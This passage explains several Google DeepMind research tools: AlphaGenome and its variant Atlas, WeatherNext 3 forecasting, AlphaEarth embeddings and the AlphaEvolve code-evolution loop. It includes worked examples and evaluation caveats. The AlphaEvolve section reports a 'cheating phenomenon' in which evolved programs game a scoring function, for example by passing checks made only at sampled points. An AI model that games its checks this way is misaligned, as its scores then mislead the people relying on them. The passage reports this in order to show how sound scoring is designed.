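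Avsec and colleagues also did not test whether AlphaGenome can predict differences between individuals, such as which of two people has a more active copy of a gene. Models of this type are known to do this badly. It is a different task from scoring one mutation at a time, because each person's DNA differs from the standard reference sequence in several million places. Many of these differences fall within the same million-letter window, where their effects can reinforce or cancel each other. AlphaGenome does not predict disease, which also depends on what the gene does, how the body develops and the person's environment.

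Google DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaGenome 2, on 11 November, four weeks after the offer to European researchers (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2*, 2026). Its user specifies a tissue, cell type or cell state along with the DNA sequence. The technical paper (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*) reports that the model finds twice as many of the mutations that alter gene activity in particular cell types, at a threshold where 90% of its answers are right. The October reports of the offer name only "AlphaGenome". Access to the new version would be considerably more useful to a group studying, for example, one type of immune cell.

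### The AlphaGenome Atlas

On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind published the results of running AlphaGenome on every possible single-letter change in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters and each can change into three others, which gives 9 billion changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) puts the collection at one petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Academic researchers can search it for free on a website.

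*Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* (Kahn, 2026) gives an average of about 27,000 predictions for each change. The Atlas also has a catalogue of more than 2,500 short DNA patterns that recur across the genome, many of which are places where control proteins attach. The team separately scored over 100 million insertions and deletions from large population databases.

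The Atlas condenses the 27,000 numbers for each mutation into one, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. The score combines AlphaGenome's predictions with those of AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's older model for changes in proteins. On its logarithmic scale, a score of 10 puts a mutation in the top 10% by predicted impact, and a score of 30 puts it in the top 0.1%. The Atlas also breaks each score down into its causes, such as splicing or gene activity.

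Even the top 0.1% of scores covers 9 million possible changes, so a high score is only a reason to look more closely. Kahn reports a test on patients with rare diseases whose genetic cause was already known. The AVI score put the responsible change among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an established ranking method. The cause was still outside AVI's top 50 in about seven cases out of ten.

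Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, used the Atlas to search data from more than 54,000 UK Biobank participants for rare non-coding changes that affect protein levels in the blood. Grouping the changes by their predicted effects produced 22% more associations than the same analysis without the Atlas. In one region, the Atlas narrowed 526 candidates to four.

Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* describes the Atlas as far less accurate than Google DeepMind's public database of AlphaFold protein structures, which biologists use routinely. Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, also told reporters that the Atlas doesn't match AlphaFold's accuracy and can miss changes in enhancers. The Atlas covers only one change to the reference genome at a time, so a researcher who wants to know how two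 mutations act together has to run the model.

### From a patient's DNA to a candidate drug

One of the first uses of the Atlas shows how the two models could work together. The genetic part of this example is real, but the drug part is hypothetical.

Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, worked with a consortium that investigates unexplained rare diseases. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe brain disorder with seizures, and earlier studies had not found the cause. The AVI score led the researchers to a change in DNM1, a gene that nerve cells need to pass signals to each other. Doctors already knew that faults in this gene can cause the disorder.

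Before relying on such a lead, a laboratory has to confirm that the patient has the change, usually by sequencing the DNA again, and check whether either parent has it. It also has to enter the position correctly. The researcher who wrote the preprint on AlphaGenome's scores once supplied a position from an outdated version of the human reference genome. The software returned a score without a warning, even though the DNA letter in the request didn't match the one at that position.

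Splicing accounted for 69% of the change's AVI score. AlphaGenome predicted that the change creates a false cutting site, so the cell leaves in a piece of RNA it would normally remove. The resulting protein would have 13 extra amino acids. Three RNA letters code for one amino acid, so the extra piece is 39 letters long and the rest of the protein should be unaffected.

The error affects a version of the gene found only in the brain, which is why earlier tests of the patient's blood had been inconclusive. Researchers therefore need to choose prediction tracks for the relevant tissue. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, for instance, uses predictions for a blood-group gene in a cell line where that gene is active.

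Laboratory experiments confirmed the splicing error in DNM1, and the researchers reclassified the change as likely to cause disease. Without those experiments, the prediction would have been only a hypothesis. Google DeepMind warns that AlphaGenome is not approved for clinical use. Laboratory work would still be needed to answer other questions, such as how much of the longer protein the patient's nerve cells make and whether it interferes with the normal version.

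A researcher could then use AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of the normal protein and the version with 13 extra amino acids, and compare them. If the added piece appeared as a neat fold with low confidence scores, the fold would probably not be real. A protein like this one is also hard to predict because it changes shape as it works, and AlphaFold 3 predicts a single still structure. To find out whether the longer protein is stable and still does its job, a laboratory would have to produce it and measure its activity. The laboratory could also determine the structure experimentally, for example with an electron microscope.

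The researcher could then add a candidate drug as a line of text and run AlphaFold 3 again. The result would show where the drug might sit, with a confidence score for that position. Checking that the predicted drug has the correct handedness takes seconds. A more demanding check, similar to the experiment by Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, is to replace the amino acids around the drug with ones unsuitable for binding it and repeat the prediction. If the drug stays where it was, the model is probably reproducing a pattern from its training data.

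Most of the work would remain even if the position were convincing. Chemists would have to make or buy the compound and measure how strongly it binds to both versions of the protein. A drug that attaches to the right place may block the protein, activate it or do nothing. The laboratory would then test the compound in nerve cells and animals, where it might prove toxic or unable to reach the brain. A trial in patients could begin only after those tests.

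A drug that binds to the protein may also be the wrong approach, because the fault arises earlier, in the RNA. Short synthetic strands called antisense oligonucleotides can attach to RNA and change how the cell splices it. *Targeted antisense oligonucleotide mediated exon skipping therapies for a recurrent CEP290 mutation* combines this approach with AlphaGenome predictions for a non-coding change in another gene. For the patient with the DNM1 change, a strand covering the false cutting site might restore the normal protein. AlphaGenome could help researchers choose where to aim the strand, but they would still need to test several in cells to find one that works without disturbing other genes.

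## WeatherNext and AlphaEarth Foundations, the two Earth models

WeatherNext forecasts the weather up to 15 days ahead, while AlphaEarth Foundations helps researchers map what the land was like in a past year.

The October news reports name WeatherNext without a version number. Google announced WeatherNext 3 six weeks before the offer, in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), so researchers would probably get that version.

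### How WeatherNext makes a forecast

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use physics equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. They calculate a few minutes of weather at a time, so a 15-day forecast takes thousands of steps on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that serves national weather services, runs the leading system of this kind.

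A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment, which meteorologists call an analysis. ECMWF makes its analysis of the whole atmosphere by combining observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft with a recent short forecast.

WeatherNext forecasts the weather without using physical equations. As Rasp, Babenko and colleagues explain in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), the model takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the next six hours. It then uses its prediction as input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast.

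In each step, the network transfers the weather from a grid to a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, with 1,024 numbers at each point. Information passes between the points through 32 layers, and the last part of the network turns the result back into temperatures, winds and so on. The developers trained the network on data for 1959 to 2015 from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and after that on ECMWF's operational data. They first trained it to predict one step at a time and later up to eight in a row, so that it learned to handle its own errors.

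A model without physics equations can produce physically impossible weather. The developers noticed that during long forecasts, quantities with natural limits, such as cloud cover, drifted to unrealistic values in isolated spots. They solved this by cutting the values off at the limit after every step.

### From many forecasts to a probability

Small errors in the starting state can grow into a completely different forecast within days. Forecasters therefore run many forecasts, called an ensemble, and see how far they spread. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has about 50 members, each with slightly different starting conditions and slightly altered calculations.

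WeatherNext 3 makes 64 forecasts. At each step of each forecast, it draws a short list of random numbers that changes how its network's layers process the data. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for WeatherNext 2, where the list had 32 numbers. The same 32 numbers apply to the whole globe, although each step of that model produces 87 million values. The forecasts therefore tend to differ in coherent ways, such as a storm taking a more northerly track, rather than through random noise at each location. WeatherNext 3 also uses two separately trained networks, in case one has learned something wrong.

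The user gets a probability by counting forecasts. If 16 of the 64 predict temperatures above 35°C in London on Friday, the probability is 25%. These probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 25% probability happen about a quarter of the time.

The training rewards a realistic spread. For each place and time, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the developers compare them with the actual value, y:

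score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. If the real temperature was 30°C and the forecasts were 28°C and 31°C, the score is 0, because they lie on either side of the truth. Forecasts of 27°C and 28°C score 2, the distance from the truth to the nearer one. If a model's two forecasts were always identical, its score would be the full error every time. Scattering them too widely would also hurt the score, because both would often be far off on the same side. On average, the model scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty. This score is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which forecasters also use to compare finished models.

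WeatherNext 3 takes about 6.3 minutes on four of Google's chips to produce one forecast, so all 64 forecasts take about 27 chip-hours. WeatherNext 2 took just under a minute per forecast on one chip of the same type. The new version needs much more computing than WeatherNext 2, but still little compared with a physics model.

### How accurate WeatherNext 3 is

To test the model on the weather of 2024, Rasp and colleagues used a version trained on data up to the end of 2023. They compared it mainly with WeatherNext 2, and with ECMWF's physics ensemble for quantities that WeatherNext 2 doesn't predict.

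For conditions higher in the atmosphere, the CRPS was roughly 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's. A forecast is therefore about as good as one WeatherNext 2 made six hours later for the same moment. Weather forecasts have traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, so six hours is two and a half years of progress at that rate.

The gains are larger near the ground. WeatherNext 3 trains directly on measurements from weather stations, and the developers held out 5% of the land stations for testing. At those stations, its short-range temperature errors were up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than the physics ensemble's. For wind, the improvement was about 5%.

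Errors in short-range rain forecasts fell by up to 60% measured against a NASA satellite product, up to 30% against American ground radar and up to 10% against rain gauges. The 60% figure is the least reliable because the NASA product was also part of the training data.

In *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), Google DeepMind says that WeatherNext can give an extra day's warning of tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 3 improved only slightly on its predecessor in forecasting cyclone tracks and wind speeds. The wind speed forecasts in its ensemble also varied too little, so they understated the uncertainty.

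### Record-breaking heat

Critics have argued that AI models fail when the weather goes beyond anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models underestimate how often temperature records are broken and by how much, and that they do worse than physics models. Much of the disagreement since has been about whether the comparison was fair.

The AI models in that study mostly gave a single forecast and had been trained to minimise squared error. Such a model predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, it predicts 37.5°C, so it would never forecast a new record if the old one was 40°C. ECMWF's Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe the same problem in the first generation of AI models, whose weather maps were too smooth. A single run of a physics model shows one possible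 outcome rather than the average, so it sometimes reaches the extreme.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three single-forecast AI models with ECMWF's physics model on forecasts of record-breaking weather in 2022. The AI models' errors were mainly missed records, while the physics model more often predicted records that didn't happen. A study that looks only at days when a record fell doesn't count false alarms, so the physics model scores better. The AI models generally did better on scores that count both kinds of error.

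WeatherNext gives a range of forecasts, so it should suffer less from averaging. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext 2 on all land areas in 2022. Three days ahead, its error in predicting whether a heat record would be broken was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, but only 9–17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast.

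However, weather services usually correct physics forecasts for known errors before using them. A simple correction of this kind reduced the share of missed records to 9–16%, as low as WeatherNext 2's. The corrected ensemble achieved this partly by predicting records too often, and WeatherNext 2 still had the better overall score. These results suggest that WeatherNext 2 beat a basic version of what weather services do, but by a smaller margin than it beat the raw forecasts.

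The results also depend on the reference data. ECMWF's operational analyses and ERA5 contained about 796,000 and 623,000 record-breaking cases for the year, but agreed on only 317,000. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the physics ensemble did better than WeatherNext 2 at some hours of the day. When they used data from 5,778 weather stations instead, WeatherNext 2 was ahead again, by 10% or 19% depending on the hour, but about half of the records at these stations were hotter than all of its forecasts.

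The study covers one variable in one year, and Alet and colleagues had used the same year to check their design while developing WeatherNext 2, which may have helped the model a little. It is still good evidence that WeatherNext 2 has no special weakness in forecasting record heat compared with physics models. The study doesn't cover extreme rain, and Rasp and colleagues didn't test WeatherNext 3 on it either. Their highest threshold was 4 millimetres in six hours, which is moderate rain.

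### Local detail and the starting state

WeatherNext 3 predicts surface weather on a grid of about 10 kilometres, the same as ECMWF's physics ensemble, and predicts temperature and humidity at up to 5 kilometres. Both resolutions are too coarse to show most individual thunderstorms. The finer predictions depend on weather stations, which are mostly in Europe and North America. An early version had strong biases in the Andes and the Himalayas, so the developers added artificial "stations" with values from ECMWF's data. In such places, the model learns to reproduce ECMWF's estimates more than to improve on them.

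Individual forecasts contain visible errors. Faint hexagons from the model's mesh appear in the rain maps, and the fine-scale temperature forecasts can jump from one six-hour step to the next. These errors largely disappear when the user calculates a median or probability from all 64 forecasts. A hydrologist who fed the forecasts into a river model one at a time would have to watch for them.

WeatherNext 3 also needs ECMWF data to start a forecast. It produces a new forecast every hour by adding satellite images, but these only supplement a conventional analysis. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the newest image is from 13:00, while the newest analysis is from 06:00. The model therefore uses ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, along with the images. The hourly updates gain two to three hours for rain forecasts, which is useful when storms develop quickly.

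This dependence became a practical problem on 12 May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded its physics system. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the upgrade strengthened the link between ocean and atmosphere and changed the treatment of sea ice. These improvements also changed the analyses that AI models start from. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues tested ECMWF's older AI model and found that its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained its model on data from the new system, and Google did the same with WeatherNext 3. A researcher who relies on either model will need a newly trained version whenever ECMWF makes a change of this size.

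### Comparison with ECMWF's own AI system

ECMWF has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally since 2025. It began using the second version on the day of the physics upgrade. The ensemble, AIFS ENS v2, uses a method similar to WeatherNext's. The network steps forward from its own predictions, and random numbers inside it produce different forecasts. ECMWF also gives most ensemble members a slightly different starting state.

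| | WeatherNext 3 | AIFS ENS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in the ensemble | 64 | 51 |
| Grid near the surface | about 10 km, or 5 km for temperature and humidity | about 30 km |
| New forecast | every hour | every six hours |
| Ocean waves | no | yes |
| Snow cover | no | yes |

Rasp and colleagues compared the two from 1 July to 11 August 2026, using the forecasts each system actually produced. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better in the upper atmosphere during the first week of the forecast. It was also clearly better for temperature and humidity at weather stations, and for rain. AIFS was about as good as WeatherNext 2 on temperature and better on rain.

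These results come from Google and cover six weeks of one season. The comparison of surface weather also favoured WeatherNext 3 somewhat, because the reference data had a finer grid than AIFS and was converted differently for each system. WeatherNext 3 still scored better on most measures after the developers allowed for this. It probably gives better forecasts for most uses on land, but six weeks is too short to show how the systems compare in winter storms.

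AIFS has advantages that such a score doesn't measure. ECMWF says version 2 adds 11 wave variables, and Clare and colleagues found that its single-forecast version had wave-height errors about 10% smaller than the physics model's. AIFS would therefore be the better choice for a group studying coastal erosion or shipping. ECMWF has also published the model and the software behind it, so a university can retrain it for its own region. WeatherNext forecasts many quantities better, but European researchers can also get good AI forecasts without it.

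### How AlphaEarth Foundations describes a place

Satellites pass over almost all land every few days, but somebody usually has to visit a field to be sure what grows there, so researchers have far more images than labels. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEarth Foundations in *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025) as a way to make better use of the few labels available.

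AlphaEarth Foundations gives each 10-metre square of land a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding, for each year. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, trained one network to compress the record of a place into these numbers and another to reverse the process. The first network receives images and radar measurements from different dates, with gaps where clouds hid the ground. The second receives the 64 numbers, a date and details of a sensor, and is trained to reproduce what that sensor measured. It can only do this well if the numbers record how the place changed during the year, such as when a field turned green and when the farmer harvested it. The developers also matched the embeddings with Wikipedia articles about places and with records of where species live.

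The individual numbers have no simple meaning. None of them stands for "greenness" or "height", for instance. Researchers use them by comparing places. Each embedding has a length of 1, so the similarity of two places, a and b, is:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄

Identical embeddings give 1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. A simple way to classify a place is to find the labelled place with the most similar embedding and copy its label. Another is a linear classifier, which has 64 weights and a constant for each class. It multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching weight, adds the results and the constant, and chooses the class with the highest total. Both methods can run on a laptop because the large network has already computed the embeddings.

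### How well the embeddings work

Brown and colleagues ran 15 tests with 11 public datasets, covering subjects such as land use, crop types, tree types and the evaporation of water from plants and soil. They compared AlphaEarth with six other ways of summarising satellite data and with simple controls, including one that used only a place's coordinates. The labelled points in each dataset were at least 1.28 kilometres apart, so that a model couldn't succeed by reusing the label of a point very close by.

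AlphaEarth's errors were on average 24% smaller than those of the next-best method when both used all the training labels, usually between 50 and 300 per class. The advantage fell to about 10% with ten labels per class and 4% with one, so AlphaEarth can't replace fieldwork altogether. Its consistency may matter more than its average lead, since the next-best method varied from test to test.

In crop mapping, AlphaEarth clearly beat the others at separating farmland from other land in Africa and at telling apart 24 crop types in Canada, but its lead on crop types in Ethiopia was within the margin of error. That could be because the Ethiopian dataset allowed only 49 training labels per class, or because many Ethiopian farms have small plots, which are hard to separate with 10-metre squares.

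The developers ran these tests themselves, and the methods they outperformed are from 2024 or earlier. Two newer systems also provide ready-made embeddings. Tessera uses data from Europe's Copernicus satellites, and ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026) lists crop monitoring among its uses. The American institute Ai2 describes its embeddings as state of the art in *OlmoEarth v1.3* (2026). A group starting a mapping project could test all three on its own labels in a few days and learn more from the results than from a published average.

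### Mapping sunflowers from 400 fields

Suppose a researcher wants to map the sunflower fields in a Romanian county in 2024. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

The researcher begins with 400 fields, 100 each of sunflower, maize, wheat and rapeseed, whose crops are known from visits or farmers' records. A two-hectare field contains about 200 squares. The researcher leaves out those at the edge, which may include a road or a neighbour's crop. The rest are nearly identical and shouldn't count as separate examples, so the researcher averages their embeddings and rescales the result to a length of 1, which leaves one list of 64 numbers per field.

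The next step is to set aside 25 fields of each crop for testing. These should come from different villages than the training fields, because neighbouring farms often share soil, weather and sowing dates. The remaining 300 fields are for training a linear classifier. It has four classes with 65 numbers each, 260 in all, and a laptop can fit them in seconds. *Exploring OlmoEarth Embeddings* (Dollins, 2026) uses a similar procedure to map land cover in a Maryland county with OlmoEarth's embeddings and free software. Dollins lives in the county, so could judge the results by eye.

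The researcher then checks the classifier's labels for the test fields. If it recognises 21 of the 25 sunflower fields and wrongly labels 6 of the other 75 as sunflower, it has found 84% of the sunflower fields, with a false-alarm rate of 8%.

Sunflowers make up a quarter of the test fields but may cover only a tenth of the county's farmland. If so, the map would show sunflowers on 0.84 × 10% + 0.08 × 90% = 15.6% of the farmland, over 50% more than there really is. Nearly half of the area marked as sunflower would be something else. The published tests of AlphaEarth have the same limitation, because they give every class equal weight no matter how rare it is.

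The researcher can correct the total using the two error rates:

true share = (mapped share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected estimate is (15.6 − 8) ÷ (84 − 8) = 10%. The correction fixes the estimate for the county but not the individual fields on the map, and the error rates are uncertain because there were so few test fields. A better map needs more labels, especially of the crops the classifier confuses with sunflower.

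Once the classifier is accurate enough, the researcher applies it to every square of farmland. A county of 5,000 square kilometres has 50 million squares, whose embeddings take up 3.2 gigabytes. To map the following year, the researcher could reuse the classifier with new embeddings. They should still visit some fields again, since a drought can make a crop look different from space.

Winter wheat would cause a further problem, because farmers sow it in autumn and harvest it the next summer. The embedding for a calendar year therefore mixes the end of one crop with the beginning of whatever follows. AlphaEarth can summarise other periods, such as October to July, but Google has published only annual embeddings. If Google's offer includes the model itself, crop researchers could request embeddings that match the growing season.

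## AlphaEvolve and the Gemini models behind it

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. Researchers in any field can use it if they have a program to start from and an automatic way to score it. AlphaEvolve is the only one of the five named tools that runs on Gemini, so it bears on whether Google's "frontier models" include Gemini.

### How the loop works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025). The user provides a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes a scoring function, which runs a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. They can add background material, such as equations or papers.

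AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks one program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a Gemini model for a better version.
3. The model answers with edits, each consisting of a piece of the existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, scores the new program and stores it in the database.

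AlphaEvolve makes new versions mainly from high-scoring programs. Its database also keeps some programs that work differently from the current best one, because a search that only refined that program could get stuck on a mediocre idea.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many proposals quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally contributed better ones. Both models are now several generations old, but AlphaEvolve can work with others. Its scoring function filters out the many useless proposals. A typical run needs thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, needed millions.

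### Two rounds with five circles

Suppose a researcher wants to fit five circles into a square with sides of length 1, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each program has to output a centre (x, y) and a radius r for every circle. The scoring function checks that each circle is inside the square and that no two overlap:

r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r

distance between two centres ≥ sum of their radii

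The score is the sum of the radii if the circles pass and 0 otherwise. The programs below are invented, but their scores follow from the geometry.

| Round | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Five circles of radius 0.1 in a row | 0.5 |
| 1 | The same row with radius 0.12 | 0 (too wide for the square) |
| 1 | Three circles below and two above, radius 1/6 | 0.833 |
| 1 | One in each corner and one in the middle, radius 0.2 | 1 |
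| 2 | The same pattern with radius 0.22 | 0 (the middle circle overlaps the others) |
| 2 | The same pattern, with a search for the best radii | 1.104 |

The best program of the first round arranges the circles like the five dots on a die. AlphaEvolve puts that program and its score into the next prompt, perhaps with the two-row program as inspiration.

In the second round, one proposal enlarges all the circles and fails. The other tries corner circles of radius r, from 0.20 to 0.25 in steps of 0.01. Each time, it gives the middle circle the largest radius that fits, √2 × (0.5 − r) − r. The sum is highest when the corner circles have a radius of 0.25 and the middle one 0.104.

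AlphaEvolve can produce programs that search for an answer instead of containing one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) call this "search mode" in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and used it for most of their problems. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far, so a single slow call to Gemini can lead to millions of attempts that each take little computation.

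The version with 26 circles has become a common test for systems like AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve raised the best sum from 2.634 to 2.63586, an improvement of 0.07%. The programs these systems write for the problem can be elaborate. *EvoAlloc* (2026) prints part of one written by a similar system. The program starts from several layouts, including a hexagonal pattern and concentric rings. For each layout, it moves the circles for up to 35,000 steps, makes finer adjustments, and calculates the largest radii that the final positions allow. It then returns the best result.

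### What makes a good score

A computer has to be able to calculate the score using little processing time, because it will do so thousands of times. Checking 26 circles takes a fraction of a second. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can also handle scores that take around 100 hours of computing each, but a thousand of those would take 100,000 hours. Google can afford that, but a university group with a share of $3 million in credits probably can't. Users can reduce the cost by testing programs on small, easy cases first and dropping those that fail.

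The score should also give credit for partial progress. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score that counts touching pairs gives no more credit for cylinders that nearly touch than for cylinders that are far apart. They got better results, and faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

A harder requirement is that programs cannot score well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues repeatedly ran into what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem may ask for a function that is never negative, while the scoring code checks this only at certain points. A program can then get a high score with a function that is negative between those points.

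Even circle-packing results depend slightly on how strictly a system checks for overlap. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve allows no overlap, while OpenEvolve, an open-source system, tolerates errors of up to a millionth. This tolerance can add roughly 0.00002 to the sum of the radii for 26 circles, where published records differ by only about 0.0001. Shrinking the circles slightly before comparing results corrects for this.

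Chance can distort scores too. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied automated searches for the best procedure for solving competition mathematics with a language model. The searches scored each procedure on only three runs. The winning procedures were less accurate when run ten times, so they had probably won partly by luck. On new questions, they did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Researchers whose scores come from noisy measurements are likely to have the same problem.

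Sources differ on how long it takes to set this up. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if a first version takes a few hours and a reliable one takes much longer.

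### Which fields it suits

AlphaEvolve is best suited to mathematics, computer science and areas of engineering with good simulators. It is much less useful where researchers have to test ideas by experiment, which Novikov and colleagues describe as its main limitation. A chemist who has to make every candidate compound in the laboratory can't test thousands of them.

Many experimental scientists could still use AlphaEvolve to improve their software. A biologist can score a program that corrects errors in DNA sequences by running it on samples with a known sequence. An interpretation of a poem can't be scored, but the humanities scholar in Rome whom the Commission's Maria Cristina Russo mentioned could score a program that reads old handwriting by comparing its output with existing transcriptions.

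AlphaEvolve may be the most useful of the five tools for the RAISE network in materials science, since none of the others is designed for that field. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published on 7 May, reports that the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make machine-learned models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. A materials group with a similar speed-up could screen more candidates on the same computers. The group would have to include accuracy in the score, or the search could produce a fast but inaccurate model.

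Simulators are a less certain case because a program can do well by exploiting their errors. The researcher eventually has to test the program in the real world.

### Google's own results

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Of the 54 matrix sizes the team tried, AlphaEvolve set a record for 14, equalled the record for 38 and did worse on two.

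Anyone can check a set of multiplications or an arrangement of circles, so it matters little that these results come from Google. AlphaEvolve's engineering results are harder to verify, though one was tested convincingly. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using scores from a simulator based on past workloads. Google tested the rule on more recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, then introduced it across its data centres. Measurements afterwards showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

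*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's launch announcement, highlights a simplified circuit that the company would use in a future chip. The technical paper adds that other software, used later in the design process, had independently found the same improvement, so the result is less impressive than it first appears.

Georgiev and colleagues then ran a larger trial, with 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve found the best known solution to most of them and a better one to several. The trial was not independent, because Adam Zsolt Wagner, one of the four researchers, had also worked on the original paper. But they reported the failures too, even on problems they tried only briefly, so their results give a better idea of what to expect than a list of successes.

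The trial showed that AlphaEvolve depends heavily on its users. Experts in a problem always got much better results than non-experts. In one experiment, the researchers asked for sets of points with a certain geometric property, and AlphaEvolve found only weak solutions. When they ran it again and told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it made progress immediately and eventually matched the known result.

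Georgiev and colleagues also compared a powerful language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less. On a simple problem, the cheaper model needed only about twice as many calls, so it was far cheaper overall, and beating the published result cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate solutions. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

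Google DeepMind's article of 7 May 2026 covers a much wider range of results but gives less detail about the methods. It reports that AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequences, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network's ability to find workable solutions to a planning problem for electricity grids, raising its success rate from 14% to more than 88%.

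Most of these figures are hard to interpret without the test designs. The grid network may have improved so much because it started out poor, and a workable solution may still be expensive. The article also doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with simpler ways of improving the same programs. The article is reasonable evidence that AlphaEvolve helps in many fields, but weak evidence of how much a new user would gain.

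### Open systems and simpler methods

AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, but its code is not public. Outside researchers have therefore built similar systems and compared their results with those Google has published.

In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles with an open-source system that needed to try only 150 programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. That system also got good results for its cost with language models that anyone can download. A group without access to Google's system could therefore do similar work.

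Gideoni and colleagues asked whether the evolutionary search is necessary. They tested two simple methods on nine of the original problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. In the first, they sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the same request many times and kept the best program. In the second, they showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and asked for more. The second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

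| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Second simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, but Gideoni and colleagues used newer Gemini models. They also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost.

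Novikov and colleagues had found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse without evolution, but they tested this on only two tasks, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. The simple methods also fell furthest behind AlphaEvolve on the spheres, so evolution may be most useful when each solution has to build on earlier ones. However, ShinkaEvolve uses evolution and did worst on the spheres, so AlphaEvolve's larger budget could explain the gap instead.

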